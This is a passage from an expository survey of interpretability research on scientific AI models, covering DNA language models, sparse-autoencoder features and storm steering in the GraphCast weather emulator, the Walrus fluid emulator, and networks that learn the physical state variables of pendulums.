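| GENERanno | Bacteria | 0.979 | 0.418 |
| Evo 2 | All domains of life | 0.974 | 0.704 |
| Nucleotide Transformer v2 | Many species | 0.951 | 0.583 |
| megaDNA | Phages | 0.910 | 0.260 |
| Caduceus | Human | 0.835 | 0.723 |
| DNABERT-2 | Many species | 0.734 | 0.650 |

Training improved every model, most of them by a large margin. Lindsey and colleagues argue that earlier studies found little benefit because their tasks were too easy. In *Evaluating the representational power of pre-trained DNA language models for regulatory genomics*, Tang, Somia and colleagues (2025) had also criticized benchmarks for being simple, but they thought this had made pretrained models look good.

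The disagreement may be smaller than it appears. Training on bacterial and phage genomes can help a model tell phages from bacteria without helping it find human enhancers. Caduceus, which trained on human DNA, gained only 0.112 on the phage task. The question remains open for other tasks, and *Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026) still cites the strength of random models as a reason to ask how efficiently genome models use their training data. A control for one concept therefore provides little evidence about another, so exons, motifs and helices each need their own control.

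The version of Evo 2 with random weights reached an MCC of 0.704, so much of the difference between phage and bacterial fragments can be detected without training the model. Phage DNA differs from bacterial DNA in how often short letter combinations occur, and even random weights can preserve such differences. The overall share of the letters G and C explains little, because the classifiers scored only between 0 and about 0.13 on shuffled fragments that kept this share. Nobody has trained an SAE on a random Evo 2 and looked for a counterpart to f/19746. Such a counterpart would probably not behave the same way, since the CRISPR experiment suggests that recognizing an array from its repeats requires training. However, letter combinations could account for part of f/19746's activity on prophages.

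### Resembling a human category without matching it

A feature resembles a human category if it is active on clear examples. To match the category, it must also be active on unclear examples and inactive on everything outside the category. A researcher who looks at the strongest activations sees mostly clear examples, so differences between the feature and the category tend to appear only in tests that cover a whole genome or chromosome.

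In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, Guan, He and Zhang (2025) ran such a comparison on HyenaDNA-small-32k, a compact model trained on the human genome. They trained an SAE with 8,192 features and compared its features with transcription-factor sites from JASPAR along chromosome 14, using precision, recall and F1 as Simon and Zou had. Some features matched individual letters, such as cytosine, but as with single amino acids, a match of this kind requires no training. Other features matched the motifs of particular transcription factors, with fairly high precision but variable recall.

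A feature with low recall might respond to one variant of a motif, or to the motif only in certain surroundings. Avsec and colleagues' work on BPNet suggests that it might instead recognize a retrotransposon that contains the motif. Such a feature would be active at many labelled sites and miss the rest, so its precision for the motif could be high even though it had not learned the motif. Guan and colleagues could check this by removing repeated DNA and scoring the features again.

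The prophage feature, f/19746, misses some prophages and is active on scrambled spacers and near other mobile DNA. A broader label, "DNA that came from somewhere else", would cover prophages, spacers and many mobile elements, and biologists would still understand it immediately. If that label is better, the feature should score higher against a combined list of these elements than against prophages alone, and the improvement should be largest in the genomes where it looked noisy. If the scattered activity still matched nothing on the longer list, the feature would need a different explanation.

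Researchers could also test the feature's name by increasing f/19746 while Evo 2 generates DNA. Viral genes in the output would support the name "prophage", while a mixture of viral and other mobile genes would support the broader name. Goodfire has reported early signs that changing Evo 2's features can influence the DNA it generates, but found this considerably harder than with a language model. So far, the evidence about f/19746 comes from changing Evo 2's input DNA and observing how the feature responds.

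## Weather and fluid models: finding a feature and then changing it

Suppose a feature in a weather model is active at every hurricane. It might represent hurricanes, or it might respond to any air with strong local spin (*vorticity*), which hurricanes always contain. It might also have no effect on the forecast. An F1 score cannot distinguish these possibilities, but intervening on the feature can help.

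If researchers change the feature and the forecast stays the same, the model was probably not using it. If the feature represents hurricanes, increasing it should lower the pressure at the storm's centre, speed up the surrounding winds and leave the weather elsewhere mostly unchanged.

Emulators suit this test because they output a complete physical state, which researchers can check against known laws. A weather model is also trained to produce the forecast itself, whereas researchers had to add a contact predictor to ESM-2.

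### Cyclones and other features in GraphCast

GraphCast is a weather emulator from Google DeepMind with 36.7 million weights. It predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from the current state and the state six hours earlier (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, *GraphCast*, 2022). Each state has 227 numbers at each of about a million grid points, including temperature, wind, humidity and pressure. GraphCast condenses these numbers onto a mesh of 40,962 nodes around the globe, updates the nodes in 16 layers, and converts the result back to the grid. Feeding each prediction back in as input extends the forecast to ten days. GraphCast beat the leading conventional forecasting system on 90% of 1,380 measures.

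GraphCast learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts makes by combining observations with a physics-based weather model. The data therefore already reflect equations that people wrote.

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained SAEs on GraphCast's representations of 40 years of weather. Their main SAE takes its input from layer 8, halfway through the network. It represents the 512 numbers at each node using 4,096 features, with at most 32 active at once.

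Many weather processes follow the sun, so MacMillan and Ouellette first looked for features with a regular rhythm. Total activity peaked at periods of half a day, a day, half a year and a year. One feature follows the belt of heavy rain near the equator, another is active over rainforests in daylight, and a third follows seasonal shifts in desert heating. Other features with a daily rhythm were harder to interpret.

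To find a cyclone feature, the researchers used maps from 2019 to 2021 on which people had marked tropical cyclones, atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air) and blocking events (high-pressure systems that stay in place and divert other weather). They fitted a separate probe to each feature, using only that feature's strength as input. The best cyclone feature, number 3243, reached an F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. The feature was active in all the major ocean basins where cyclones form and followed individual storms such as Typhoon Hagibis.

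Only about one node in 10,000 lies inside a cyclone. A probe that marked every node would have an F1 of just 0.0002, so 0.48 is a good result. But the rarity of cyclones may also make the neuron look worse than it is. Suppose a neuron is active at every cyclone node and at 2% of the others. It marks about 200 wrong nodes for each correct one, so its precision is 1/201 and its F1 is about 0.01. MacMillan and Ouellette call the neuron's score essentially random, but a neuron that scores this low could still contain a broad signal for cyclones.

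The SAE made less difference for the other two events. A single neuron scored 0.30 for atmospheric rivers, close to the SAE features, perhaps because these rivers depend strongly on water vapour, which GraphCast receives directly. For blocking events, no feature in any of the SAEs scored above about 0.1. Either the search missed this standard meteorological concept, or GraphCast does not represent it as a single feature. A blocking event lasts for days, so the category may be of little help to a model that predicts six hours at a time.

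### Sea ice, the mesh and random weights

One feature rises and falls over the year with the extent of Arctic sea ice, and another with the extent of Antarctic sea ice. GraphCast neither takes sea ice data as input nor predicts sea ice, and MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers the ice from other data.

The inputs that Lam and colleagues list make this plausible, because they include a map of land and sea and the air temperature two metres above the surface, and winter air is much colder over ice than over open water. But the inputs also include latitude and the time of year, so a feature that meant "polar ocean in late winter" would follow nearly the same yearly curve without containing any information about ice. Comparing years with unusually large and small amounts of ice would help separate the two explanations. MacMillan and Ouellette say they have shown only a correlation.

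Other features, the *grid-locked* ones, are active in a pattern that follows the structure of GraphCast's mesh and has little to do with the weather. GraphCast's designers built the mesh from a 20-sided solid with 12 corners, then divided every triangle into four, six times. Nodes from the early rounds keep long-distance links, while the last nodes added have only short ones. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, found similar traces in two other weather models, Aurora and ArchesWeather, whose internal calculations leave checkerboards or larger tiles on the forecast.

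A feature tied to the model's mesh would match nothing on a list of weather phenomena, but anyone who knows how the mesh was built can understand it. Some unmatched features in protein and DNA models may also reflect the models' architecture.

MacMillan and Ouellette then trained SAEs on a GraphCast with random weights. Those features had daily and seasonal peaks too, so a regular rhythm is not evidence of learning. Judged by eye, the 20 most active features from the trained model looked much more like weather patterns than the 20 from the random model, which mostly marked particular regions of the globe. There is also some doubt about the sea-ice features, because a random feature that marked the polar oceans and varied with their temperature might follow the ice too. It would help to know the F1 score of the random model's best cyclone feature.

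### Strengthening and weakening Hurricane Ida

MacMillan and Ouellette tested the cyclone feature on Hurricane Ida, starting the forecast on 28 August 2021 as the storm was rapidly intensifying. At each six-hour step, they multiplied the strength of feature 3243 by 1 + γ, added back the SAE's reconstruction error and ran the remaining layers. They tried seven values of γ between −0.5 and 0.5 and ran each forecast for ten days.

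Higher values of γ made the storm stronger, with faster winds and lower central pressure, and lower values made it weaker. With γ = 0.5, the storm grew without limit and became unphysical. In the other runs, it kept roughly the same path and died out over land, as hurricanes do. The other cyclones tested responded similarly.

They then checked whether the altered storms obeyed the laws that govern real ones. Around the eye of a hurricane, three forces on the air nearly balance:

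g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + f v

Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the eye, v is the speed of the wind circling it, g is gravity, and f depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward pull of the low pressure. The right side is the centrifugal force plus the Coriolis force.

For a wind of 40 metres per second, 50 km from the eye at 28 degrees north, the right side is 0.032 + 0.003 = 0.035 metres per second squared, so the pressure surface must slope by about 3.5 metres per kilometre. If the wind rises by 10%, the slope must steepen by about 20%. A model that increased all its numbers near the storm by the same percentage would fail this test.

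For intermediate values of γ, the winds in GraphCast's forecast closely matched the winds calculated from its pressure field. Conservation of mass and the balance between gravity and vertical pressure also largely held.

This is good evidence that GraphCast uses the feature to predict how strong a storm will be. It is weaker evidence that the feature contains a full concept of a hurricane, because if the change affected only the spin of the air, the eight later layers might adjust the pressure to match. MacMillan and Ouellette raise this possibility, which they call self-repair.

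Work by Beylich and colleagues makes self-repair more plausible. They turned the middle layers of GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather into weather maps. Each layer represents information differently, so they fitted a linear translation from each layer's form to the last layer's, then applied the model's decoder. In all three models, the early layers mostly set large-scale patterns and the later ones added finer detail.

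They also measured how far the winds departed from geostrophic balance, a simpler version of the hurricane equation without the v²/r term. At scales above about 1,000 km, the decoded winds were mostly close to balance from the start. At smaller scales, the imbalance shrank by about 30% across the network. A hurricane's core is much smaller than 1,000 km, so the later layers seem to adjust wind and pressure at that scale. Some of the early balance may come from the translations, which were fitted to reproduce the model's final state.

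The experiment multiplied the feature's strength, so it could alter existing storms but not start one in calm air, where the strength is zero. Adding the feature's direction over a warm, quiet ocean would be a harder test. A cyclone feature should produce the beginnings of a storm there, with a warm core and heavy rain, while a vorticity feature might produce only a short-lived swirl. Adding random directions of the same size would show how much of the response is specific to this feature.

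### Adding heat over Europe

Cheon (2026), in *Beyond Linear Superposition*, did add a direction in a smaller weather model called SONNY. Cheon's SAE has 1,024 features, each with its own learned response curve. Feature 590 is concentrated over western Europe and was most active on 27 June 2019, at the peak of a record heatwave.

Cheon added this feature's direction to forecasts for five days of the heatwave. The largest amount added raised the average temperature over Europe by 1.4 °C and temperatures in parts of France and the Iberian Peninsula by more than 3 °C, with almost no change elsewhere. The warming was nearly proportional to the amount added. Pressure surfaces in the middle of the atmosphere rose and sea-level pressure fell, which fits strong heating beneath a blocking high.

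The change was made in SONNY's last full-width block, so little computation remained before the output. A proportional response is expected if the direction passes almost directly into the forecast, so this test reveals less about SONNY's internal computation than a change halfway through the model would. "Heatwave" may be too broad a name, since heatwaves can occur on any continent and this feature is tied to one region. Cheon's abstract also mentions steering a typhoon feature, but the experiments in the text cover only the heatwave feature.

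### Do the same features return when researchers retrain the SAE?

MacMillan and Ouellette's feature 3243 comes from a single SAE. As Parsan and colleagues warned, a feature might not reappear in an SAE trained on the same data from a different random starting point, or *seed*. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs with about 131,000 features for the language model Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. SAEs that cap the number of active features, like MacMillan and Ouellette's, depended more on the seed than the older kind that penalizes total activation.

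Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on a smaller language model, GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close counterpart in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most features appeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction of the model's activity, and removing them damaged the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones.

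Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the representation in every SAE, so they were not just noise. An SAE may find the right region but divide it differently each time it is trained, just as positions on a flat field can be described with axes pointing north and east or with axes pointing north-east and north-west. A feature that disappears after retraining may therefore be part of something real in the model, but it would be a mistake to treat that particular feature as one of the model's concepts.

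Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, brought this question to GraphCast. They trained five SAEs with different seeds at each of its 16 layers and compared the features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. They measured three attributes at 2,115 moments, six hours apart:

- Position: the overlap between a feature's active nodes and the area of strong winds, scored by F1.
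- Intensity: how closely the feature's highest strength in a storm matches the storm's deepest drop in pressure, with both rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- Pressure structure: the correlation between the feature's strength and the pattern of low pressure around the storm.

In their main SAE for layer 8, the best position feature had a median F1 of 0.51, close to MacMillan and Ouellette's result. The score varied over a storm's life. For Hurricane Dorian, it was low while the storm was forming, reached 0.85 near the storm's peak in September 2019, and was low again as the storm weakened. This feature may represent well-organized cyclones better than cyclones in general.

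To measure how widely an attribute is spread, Liu and colleagues gave each feature a share pᵢ of the total score and calculated an effective number of features:

N = 1 ÷ Σᵢ pᵢ²

N measures how many features a score is spread across. If one feature has the whole score, N is 1, and if four share it equally, N is 4. The four best position features scored 0.512, 0.203, 0.186 and 0.154. Their shares of their combined score are 0.49, 0.19, 0.18 and 0.15, which gives N ≈ 3.1 for these four. Across the whole SAE, N was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for pressure structure and 703 for intensity. The overlap between position and pressure structure was concentrated in about four features.

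These numbers probably overstate how many features GraphCast spreads the information across. In the example, N is above 3 even though one feature is far better than the rest, and many features with an F1 below 0.1 contribute to the 18.5. The figure for intensity is even harder to interpret, because it credits a feature for coming closer to the storm's intensity than a feature that is always inactive. A feature with about the same moderate strength in most storms would therefore score well without tracking intensity.

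In the five SAEs trained on layer 8 with different seeds, the best position feature had an F1 between 0.35 and 0.51. Its lead over the second-best feature ranged from 0.03 to 0.31, and in one SAE a different feature matched the pressure structure best. The general pattern recurred across seeds, with several features related to each attribute and some related to both position and pressure structure. It is therefore safer to say that GraphCast contains information about cyclones in a form that SAEs repeatedly find than to say that it has a cyclone feature.

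Liu and colleagues also compared each layer's best position feature with the storm's current state and its state six hours later. In the early layers, the feature matched the current position better. From layer 8 onward it matched the later position better, and from layer 9 the same was true of pressure structure. The network seems to move the storm forward in time from layer to layer. Feature 3243 comes from the layer where this switch occurs, so its label could mean "a cyclone is here" or "a cyclone will be here in six hours".

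A cyclone's position, strength and pressure pattern vary together in nature, so some of the sharing between features may come from the storms themselves. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they tested whether features correspond to physical concepts, not whether the model uses those features. Repeating the Ida experiment with the best feature from each of the five SAEs would show whether the effect also holds when the SAE is retrained.

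### Steering simulations in Walrus

Two research teams have studied Walrus, a fluid emulator from the research group Polymathic AI, and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Walrus has 1.3 billion weights and was trained on simulations of 19 kinds of physical system, from ordinary fluids to plasmas and exploding stars. Both teams focused on shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other. The flow can stay smooth (*laminar*), or the boundary between the layers can roll up into vortices.

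Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, started with a concept and looked for its direction. They ran Walrus on 18 shear-flow settings with vortices and 10 without, recorded the activity of the last of its 40 blocks, and subtracted one average from the other:

Δ = (average with vortices) − (average without vortices)

The evidence comes from adding Δ, scaled by a number α, to Walrus's activity during a new simulation and observing the result. The existence of Δ alone is not evidence, because any two groups of simulations have such a difference.

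Subtracting the vortex direction from a flow with two large vortices gradually smoothed them away. This result is weak on its own because Walrus predicts how the fluid changes from one step to the next, so any intervention that pushed those changes towards zero would preserve the initial smooth flow. Fear and colleagues therefore also added the direction to a laminar flow. Small values of α caused slight disturbances, and values of about 0.4 to 0.5 produced well-formed vortices.

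They found two more directions in the same way. One came from simulations in which a dye spreads quickly or slowly through the fluid, and this direction blurred or sharpened the boundary between layers. The other came from running the same simulations at two frame rates, and that direction made vortices form earlier or later.

They then applied the shear-flow directions to other systems. In a simulation of colliding gases, the vortex direction produced more and larger swirls, especially along shock fronts, where vortices are expected. The speed direction made the shocks move faster or slower. In a fluid heated from below, the vortex direction increased or reduced convection. Most surprisingly, the vortex direction turned small moving spots into spirals in the Gray-Scott system, a simulation of two reacting chemicals with no flowing fluid.

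Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus may have an abstract representation of rotation. But Gray-Scott systems form spirals on their own at other settings, so a disturbance unrelated to rotation might also turn the spots into spirals. A comparison with random directions would be especially useful here.

Δ may partly reproduce the original vortices rather than represent a general concept, because its full version has a separate value for every location and so includes information about where those vortices were. When Fear and colleagues subtracted this version from a laminar flow, the pressure pattern inverted instead of flattening. In the heated fluid, adding and subtracting it both increased convection. When they averaged Δ over all locations, adding and subtracting it had opposite effects, as they should. The averaged version is therefore better evidence for a general concept, although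 it produced smaller vortices even at a higher dose.

The team judged the results mainly by eye, without the force-balance test that MacMillan and Ouellette used. They leave open whether Walrus simulates a real disturbance, follows altered but consistent physics, or only makes the output look more like a vortex. Flows close to forming vortices needed only a small intervention and looked realistic afterwards, while those far from that point needed large interventions that badly distorted the pressure and velocity.

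### Features that did not keep their meaning

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, approached Walrus from the other direction. They trained an SAE with 22,528 features on a middle block, then looked for features related to *enstrophy*, which measures the total amount of spin in a flow:

E = ∫ ω² dx

Here ω is the vorticity at each point, and the integral covers the whole fluid. Because the vorticity is squared, clockwise and anticlockwise spin both add to the enstrophy, and doubling the spin everywhere quadruples it. Physicists use enstrophy to study how motion passes between large and small scales.

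For one reference simulation, the researchers calculated the enstrophy at each time step and compared it with each feature's total activity using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when one quantity always increases with the other. The best feature reached 0.85. To see what chance could produce, they shuffled the enstrophy values 100 times and recalculated the correlations, which gave a threshold of 0.30.

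About 10% of the features correlated with enstrophy according to the paper's text, or 6% according to a figure caption. Either share is more than a thousand features, so the correlation does little to identify the ones that represent enstrophy.

The shuffling may have set the threshold too low. The simulated flow is two-dimensional and the equations contain no outside force, so viscosity can only reduce enstrophy. Any feature that gradually fades will therefore correlate strongly with enstrophy, whatever it represents. Shuffling the time steps destroys this trend, so the chance correlations come out smaller than they should. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald's second ranking, which used the rate at which enstrophy changes, fits this explanation, since its best correlation was only 0.50, barely above its threshold of 0.48.

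They also mapped where the top features were active in three simulations with different fluid properties. At time step 15, the maps for two of the simulations were very similar. Feature 8245, for example, marked the same kind of channel between fluid layers in both. At later steps the two maps no longer resembled each other, and vortices of similar shape did not reliably activate the same features. The third simulation showed few clear patterns at any time.

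### How far the two Walrus studies disagree

| | Fear and colleagues | Rosenfeld and Sonnewald |
|---|---|---|
| Part of Walrus | Last block | Middle block |
| Source of directions | Difference between two chosen groups | SAE trained without labels |
| Human concept | Vortices, diffusion, speed | Enstrophy |
| Forecasts | Many steps, each built on the last | One step from simulated data |
| Test | Add the direction and watch the flow | Correlate features with enstrophy |

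These differences explain most of the apparent conflict. A flow can have enstrophy without having vortices, because even a smooth shear flow has vorticity wherever neighbouring layers move at different speeds. Walrus could therefore distinguish flows with vortices from flows without them and still have no feature for total enstrophy.

A model can also have a vortex direction even if no single SAE feature represents vortices. If the SAE divides information about vortices among hundreds of features, the right combination of them would still form a single direction. Fear and colleagues' subtraction would find that direction, but Rosenfeld and Sonnewald could have missed it because they examined features one at a time.

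The choice of block also matters. The last block feeds directly into the decoder, which must output Walrus's prediction in human quantities, namely pressures and velocities, while a middle block doesn't have to use those quantities. Fear and colleagues suspect that steering would also work in somewhat earlier blocks but did not test them.

The methods differ most in their ability to reveal unfamiliar concepts. Fear and colleagues chose the concept when they sorted the simulations into groups. Their success shows that Walrus responds to a human distinction, but they could have had much the same success if Walrus organized most of its knowledge in some other way. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald's SAE could have separated out unfamiliar concepts, but a ranking by enstrophy would not have shown that they were unfamiliar.

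The differences in method do not fully explain why features lost their pattern partway through a simulation. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald used the same SAE throughout, so a change of seed cannot be the reason. They suggest that Walrus may blur the flow or spread its representation over many weak features as the simulation becomes more complicated. But they add that the SAE, the choice of a single layer or the ranking method could have created the effect. They do not decide whether Walrus has learned an effective shortcut or something beyond human intuition.

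Applying both methods to the same block would narrow this down. Researchers could calculate the vortex direction at the middle block, express it as a sum of SAE features, and repeat this at several stages of a simulation. If the direction kept producing vortices while its component features changed, Walrus would have a stable concept that the SAE divides badly. If the direction itself stopped working at later stages, Walrus's representation of vortices would be changing as the flow develops.

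## Whether networks learn the physicist's variables

Meteorologists can't say exactly which internal variables a good weather emulator should have, so an unfamiliar feature in GraphCast or Walrus is hard to judge. A pendulum is a simpler case. Given its angle and its angular velocity (how fast the angle is changing), the laws of motion determine everything it does next. Physicists call a minimal set of such quantities *state variables*. If a network learns to predict a pendulum's motion, researchers can compare the network's internal variables with these two.

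### A narrow bottleneck

Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, built a network called SciNet around a bottleneck. An encoder turns a series of observations into a few numbers, which form the bottleneck. A decoder receives only those numbers and a question, such as where a pendulum will be at a certain time, and answers it. Researchers therefore have only a few numbers to interpret to find out what information about the pendulum the decoder uses.

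For a pendulum that gradually loses its swing, SciNet had a bottleneck of three numbers. After training, one held the pendulum's frequency, another held its rate of damping, and the third stayed at zero. For two colliding particles, a single number held their total angular momentum. To predict measurements on quantum systems, SciNet needed two numbers for one qubit (the simplest quantum system) and six for a pair, which matches standard theory.

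In the best-known example, SciNet received the positions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict them week by week. Its two bottleneck numbers depended on the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, the description Copernicus introduced.

This result depended heavily on the experiment's design. Iten and colleagues allowed SciNet to update its bottleneck numbers only by adding a constant each week, and they simulated circular orbits. On such orbits, Earth advances by 6.9 degrees a week and Mars by 3.7, as seen from the Sun. Mars seen from Earth speeds up, slows down and sometimes moves backwards, so adding a constant to its angle each week would not predict its position.

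However, each of SciNet's numbers was a mixture of the two angles. The sum of the angles advances by 10.6 degrees a week, as steadily as either angle alone, so the training did not favour the angles that Copernicus would have used. In the pendulum experiment, the team had also encouraged the bottleneck numbers to be statistically independent, which favours separate numbers for frequency and damping. Iten and colleagues acknowledge that such requirements are human choices, not properties of the physical system.

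### Counting a pendulum's variables from video

*Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a three-step method that starts from raw video, without specifying how many variables the network should use.

1. **Predict the video.** A network receives two consecutive frames and predicts the next two. It needs two because a single frame shows where the pendulum is but not how it is moving. Each frame contains 49,152 numbers, and the network condenses the pair into a much shorter list, with 64 entries in one version.
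2. **Estimate the number of variables.** The pendulum has far fewer than 64 independent ways to vary, so the lists it produces lie on a surface of lower dimension. The number of neighbouring points within a small distance r of any point on that surface grows in proportion to rᵈ, where d is the *intrinsic dimension*. If doubling r gives 4 times as many neighbours, d is 2. If it gives 16 times as many, d is 4.
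3. **Compress to that number.** A second network squeezes each list into exactly d numbers and reconstructs the list from them. Chen and colleagues call these d numbers *neural state variables*. They could not skip this step by shrinking the first network's list to d entries, because its predictions then broke down.

For systems with a known answer, the appendix by Chen and colleagues gives these estimates:

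| System | True number | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2.05 |
| Double pendulum (one arm hanging from another) | 4 | 4.71 |
| Swing stick (two linked rods) | 4 | 4.89 |
| Elastic double pendulum (one arm is a spring) | 6 | 5.34 |

The team rounded each estimate to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs. This makes all four estimates correct, whereas rounding to the nearest whole number would have given 5 for every system except the single pendulum. The method therefore came close to the right number on its own but needed some human knowledge of physics to get it exactly.

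Naming the variables was harder. Columbia Engineering (2022) reported in a statement on the study that two of the double pendulum's four variables loosely matched the angles of its arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations but found no good match. Each time they restarted the program, it produced the same number of variables, but different ones.

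The four variables still contained information about the velocities. Chen and colleagues trained a small network to translate all four together into the usual quantities. Its errors were about 10 degrees for each arm's angle, and 88 and 127 degrees per second for the angular velocities. At 60 frames per second, the velocity errors amount to 1.5 and 2.1 degrees per frame. The translation is rough, but much better than one based on the four main components of the longer list, which had velocity errors of at least 164 and 322 degrees per second.

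### Two descriptions of the same pendulum

A small example shows how a set of variables can contain the velocity even though no single variable matches it. Let a be a pendulum's angle and w its angular velocity, in units that make the two similar in size. Suppose a = 0.3 and w = 0.5, and a network stores two mixtures instead:

p = a + w = 0.8
q = a − w = −0.2

Anyone who knows the rule can recover the original values:

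a = (p + q)/2 = (0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.3
w = (p − q)/2 = (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5

The pairs (a, w) and (p, q) therefore carry the same information, but p alone does not determine the pendulum's state. It is 0.8 for this pendulum, for one at rest at an angle of 0.8, and for one passing through the bottom at a speed of 0.8. If a and w vary independently and by similar amounts, p has a correlation of only about 0.71 with each. A researcher who checked one variable at a time would find only loose matches.

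The mixtures also obey laws that are just as simple. With suitable units of time, a pendulum making small swings follows

da/dt = w and dw/dt = −a

and substituting the mixtures gives

dp/dt = −q and dq/dt = p

The energy is proportional to a² + w², which is 0.34 here and equals (p² + q²)/2. For small swings, the angle has no physical advantage over p, and people prefer it because they can see it. For large swings, −a becomes −sin a, and the mixtures p and q become more awkward because the sine appears in both of their equations.

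A network that stores p and q describes a familiar state in an unfamiliar way. Anyone who can add and halve numbers can learn this description, so it is not an alien concept. The angle and angular velocity of an ideal pendulum fully determine its state, so a model of the pendulum cannot contain any information about that state that physicists lack. Experiments on simple systems can show whether networks describe a known state the way people do, but not whether a network would find something new in a system that people understand less well.

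A translation can also exist without being much help. A network could divide the range of each of the double pendulum's four variables into ten intervals and shuffle the resulting 10,000 blocks. Every state would still have its own code, and a table with 10,000 entries would undo the shuffling. But someone with the table could only look up how the code would change if an arm swung slightly faster, not predict it. A translation gives people a concept only if it is short enough to reason with and works for new states. The small network that Chen and colleagues trained as a translator shows that the information is present, but a person cannot reason with that network.

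### Smooth variables and readable formulas

Zhang and Lipson (2024), in *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition*, found a problem similar to the shuffled blocks in the neural state variables from the earlier study, which Lipson had also worked on. As a pendulum swung smoothly, its variables jumped abruptly from one frame to the next.

The new method, TIDE, penalizes sudden changes in the variables over time. It also predicts each next state with a small network, which encourages simple laws of motion. Zhang and Lipson chose these requirements because the variables human scientists use typically change smoothly and follow simple laws.

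They then searched for formulas that would express the new variables in terms of the usual ones. For the single pendulum, the first variable was approximately

z₀ = (0.27 − 0.15 sin(θ + 1.48)) sin(2θ − 0.9) − 0.74 sin θ − 0.26

where θ is the angle. The formula is clumsy, but it doesn't contain the angular velocity, and its largest term is simply −0.74 sin θ. A physicist could work with this variable after a little practice.

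For the double pendulum, the average squared error of the formulas fell from 0.26 for the old variables to 0.007 for the new ones, but the estimated mutual information with the human variables rose only from 1.35 to 1.39. The old variables apparently contained nearly as much information about the angles and velocities, but in a form that no simple formula could express.

Zhang and Lipson report that no combination of elementary functions captured the old variables. This is partly because their search used only sines, addition, subtraction and multiplication, which always produce continuous results and so could not have described a variable that jumps.

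TIDE's variables resemble human ones partly by design, as SciNet's did. TIDE shows that a few general preferences can lead to readable variables without any labels for angle or speed, though in the earlier study accurate prediction did not produce such variables without those preferences. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) adds a requirement that the variables change smoothly, so that researchers can calculate a rate of change at every state and analyse the system much as they would an ordinary equation of motion.

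Zhang and Lipson also re-estimated how many variables each system needs. On the same benchmark videos, the original method now gave 3.52 for the double pendulum and 4.46 for the elastic one, while TIDE gave 4.02 and 6.00. The estimates disagreed more for a fire, for which the correct number is unknown. Columbia Engineering had reported 24, the repeat of the original method gave about 10, and TIDE gave 8. The count is therefore a rough guide for unfamiliar systems.

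The most useful number of variables also depends on their purpose. Moore, Mann and Chen (2024), in *Automated Global Analysis of Experimental Dynamics through Low-Dimensional Linear Embeddings*, trained networks to find coordinates in which a system obeys linear equations. A pendulum needed three of these coordinates, one more than the minimum. The coordinates are unfamiliar, but they make some of the analysis easier because researchers can use standard methods for linear equations to split the pendulum's motion into separate parts that oscillate or decay.

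In the same study, three coordinates were enough for the Hodgkin–Huxley model of a nerve cell, which has four variables in its usual form. Moore and colleagues take this as a sign that the usual four are partly redundant. The simulated cells may instead have visited only some of the states that the four variables allow.

### Energy in a video model

A network has less freedom in how it represents a pendulum's energy than in how it represents angle and velocity. Without friction, the energy stays constant during each run and differs between runs. Any other quantity that behaves this way is essentially a function of the energy, so a search for constant quantities can find only the energy in some form.

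Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, ran such a search on DreamerV3, a network that learns to predict video, after training it on a simulated pendulum. The search looked for a quantity C, calculated from the network's internal state, that minimized

(average variance of C within a run) ÷ (total variance of C)

The denominator excludes quantities that are constant everywhere and so give no information about the pendulum. Bao used the true energy only afterwards, to check the result. In three separately trained networks, the correlation between C and the energy ranged from 0.967 to 0.975.

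In a control using six untrained networks with random weights, the correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.91. Even random weights can preserve enough information about position and speed for the search to build something like energy from it. A correlation of 0.9 would therefore be poor evidence of learning. The close agreement among the trained networks is stronger evidence.

Bao also trained networks on a pendulum with friction, whose energy is not constant. The same search found no constant quantity in these networks, so the search does not always produce one.

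Bao intervened on C to test whether it matters for prediction. When the network predicts many frames ahead without seeing new ones, C slowly drifts. Bao pushed it back towards its starting value at every step, which lowered the error over 50 steps by 2.9% to 3.5% in the three networks. Doing the same with random quantities usually made predictions worse, with a median increase in error of 54%. However, the benefit of correcting C was small, and in one of the networks 3 of the 20 random quantities worked better than C. Bao could not explain why that network differed.

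### Motion in large video models

Networks trained on large collections of video might represent motion differently from networks that see only a pendulum. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) examines V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, which learn by filling in hidden parts of videos. The team showed the models simulated clips of a ball rolling in a straight line and trained probes to predict the ball's motion from each layer.

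The probes could recover speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but the direction of motion only from about a third of the way through the network. At the same depth, probes began to distinguish possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing or a cube turning into a cone. In V-JEPA 2, their accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to between 85% and 95%.

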